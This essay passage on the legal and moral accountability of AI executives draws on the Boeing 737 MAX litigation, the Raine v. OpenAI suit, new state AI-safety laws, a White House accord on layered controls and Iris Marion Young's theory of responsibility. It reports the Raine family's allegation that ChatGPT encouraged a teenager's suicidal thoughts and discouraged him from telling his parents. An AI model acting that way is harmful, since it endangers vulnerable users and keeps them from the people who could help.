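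Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. They breach this duty if they set up no system for reporting those risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. The complaint alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, didn't discuss safety regularly, and had no procedure for managers to report safety problems to it. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the suit against the directors go ahead, ruling only that these allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

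This duty also applies to the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies are incorporated in Delaware. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended it to senior managers. But the duty is owed to the company, so a hacked business or a bereaved family can't use it to recover anything. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, so shareholders would probably have to show that directors ignored warnings that reached them.

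The criminal cases ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge if the company paid $2.5 billion and met certain conditions for three years. Prosecutors concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken those conditions. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and the government then accepted a $1.1 billion agreement with no guilty plea. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, though he thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable.

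Prosecutors charged only one person. They accused Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him after less than two hours. Boeing's board had fired the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors about the plane's safety, without admitting or denying them.

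Forkner was the individual who faced the most serious accusation and, as at NASA, he ranked well below the people who had set the schedule. Vaughan doubts that punishment deters people who think they are doing their jobs properly, and her doubt may apply to him. It applies less to executives who choose a launch date and negotiate the penalties for missing a target, because they are already comparing costs.

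### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family cites competition as evidence against a lab. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them.

The parents suing OpenAI over their teen's suicide say that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, they allege that the launch was moved to May 13, 2024, one day before Google presented a competing Gemini model, and that this cut months of planned evaluation to seven days. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* adds that Altman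 allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The Raines present OpenAI's race with Google as a motive, though OpenAI's lawyers could present it as a reason for leniency. If Altman knew that his staff wanted more time and refused it to beat a rival by a day, he took the risk deliberately. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if a defendant consciously disregarded people's safety. When the defendant is a company, it generally matters whether a senior manager made or approved the decision. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, makes the same argument and alleges that Altman rushed the model out because he feared that OpenAI was falling behind.

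The case also shows how an executive can become personally liable. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* lists Altman as an individual defendant and includes claims of negligence and of strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. An officer can be liable for harm he personally directed or took part in, but not for everything his company does. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate suit on June 1, also lists Altman as a defendant.

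The Raines still have to prove that better testing would have made a difference. OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested the model's safety almost entirely with single prompts, although people are most vulnerable in long conversations. If so, six more months of the same tests might have found nothing. The family can reply that the staff who wanted more time might have used it to test longer conversations.

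The case is moving slowly, and no jury has yet decided whether a week of testing was negligent. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with 11 similar cases and halted all of them until a new judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI and Altman supported combining the cases, and Adam's father opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families were still fighting OpenAI in court in December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

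### What the state laws require

Lawsuits come after the harm. Three states have also passed laws that tell large AI developers what to do beforehand.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
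| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first any state has required (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of these laws sets a minimum length for safety tests. California's comes closest to addressing shortened tests, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can still test less because its rivals do, but it may have to explain that publicly.

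The three laws place duties on companies, and none appears to make a named executive personally liable for a risky release. The maximum fine is $1 million in California and for a first violation in New York, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under financial law, by contrast, the chief executive of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Amodei now has that duty for Anthropic's accounts but no equivalent duty for the safety of its models.

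California's law makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Large developers must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If that procedure works, a warning like the one two OpenAI employees emailed to executives before July 2026 should also reach the board. Directors who then did nothing would be in a worse position than Boeing's directors, since Boeing's shareholders complained that safety reports hardly reached the board.

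### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

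1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

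The fourth layer is a board safety committee, which Boeing's board allegedly lacked. It would make particular directors responsible for asking about safety and create a record of what they heard. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly ignore a clear warning can be liable, so the committee could make it riskier for a board to do nothing.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law.

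Sacks is right in the sense that the signatories accepted a set of tasks and can no longer easily say that monitoring their own models is somebody else's job. But accepting responsibility for a task doesn't by itself mean accepting consequences for doing it badly. A father who agrees to watch the children at a pool has taken on a duty, and we find out whether he is answerable when a child gets hurt and he has to explain where he was. The accord doesn't say who may demand an explanation from a signatory, or what happens if the explanation is poor.

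The accord may still have some legal effect, because a plaintiff in a negligence case could use it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. A lab that signed it and then ran tests without monitoring would struggle to argue that monitoring was unusual or impractical. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a lab also can't rely on low industry standards to protect it.

### Blame and responsibility for the future

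The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted to separate these two senses of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and can't find another she can afford near her job. Her landlord and the rental agents treat her decently and break no rules. She may become homeless anyway, because thousands of people pursue their own reasonable aims in a housing market that leaves people like her vulnerable.

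We usually assign responsibility by looking back at a harm, finding the people who caused it and blaming them. Young calls this the liability model. She thinks it works well for theft or fraud but poorly for Sandy's case, because nobody in it did anything clearly wrong. Under her alternative, the social connection model, people who contribute to an unjust structure by taking part in it share a responsibility to change it, even if they aren't to blame for it. They can change it only by acting together, and they have more responsibility if they have more power over it or benefit more from it.

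Under the liability model, a chief executive must account for particular decisions, including why the test lasted a week, who asked for more time, and what he told them. If his reasons are inadequate, he should compensate the people he harmed, and perhaps lose his job. Under Young's model, he should instead work with others to make careful decisions easier for everyone. He could support audits that would bind his own company, or send the Justice Department a plan for a narrow joint pause. By her criteria, he has far more responsibility than a junior engineer or a ChatGPT subscriber, because he has more power and gains more from the race.

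Young's model could also become an excuse. An executive might call the race a structural problem, promise to help fix it, and so avoid questions about last year's test. Young didn't intend this, and she kept the liability model for identifiable wrongdoers. AI executives are much easier to identify than the many people behind Sandy's trouble. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and emails and launch calendars can show who decided what.

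The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises a further objection in her foreword to Young's book. If people have a responsibility to act and do nothing, then after enough time they are to blame. Otherwise they could keep renewing the same promise without ever having to answer for breaking it. Her point seems right, and it applies well to the labs. An executive who said in 2023 that the industry needed a way to slow down could reasonably have done little about it yet. In 2026 he should be able to list what he has done since.

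### Testing Amodei's statement for consistency

Amodei wrote in November that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. That premise makes it hard to put all the blame on the race. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

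He can believe this and still cite competition. In the same essay he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and pressure can make a good choice harder without making it impossible. The mention of governing societies is also fair, because officials who refuse to make rules deserve some of the blame. But he can't say that deciding to test less or release a model early made no difference.

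He also has to apply the premise to decisions that make his company look bad. In October he asked for credit for nine costly decisions. According to Constantin, he said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, and that he was "proud of our track record". If holding Mythos back for four months was a choice that made the world safer, then signing $500 billion of computing deals was also a choice. Ordinary business reasons may explain why a company would sign those deals, but by his own premise he should also explain how they affected the risk.

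Amodei's defense of dropping the promise to pause does better on this test, because Anthropic published its reasons and outsiders can examine them. He also said he took responsibility for what the company could have handled better. But Boeing's board could fire Muilenburg, whereas Anthropic's founders largely control their company, so it is unclear who could make Amodei accept a consequence he didn't choose.
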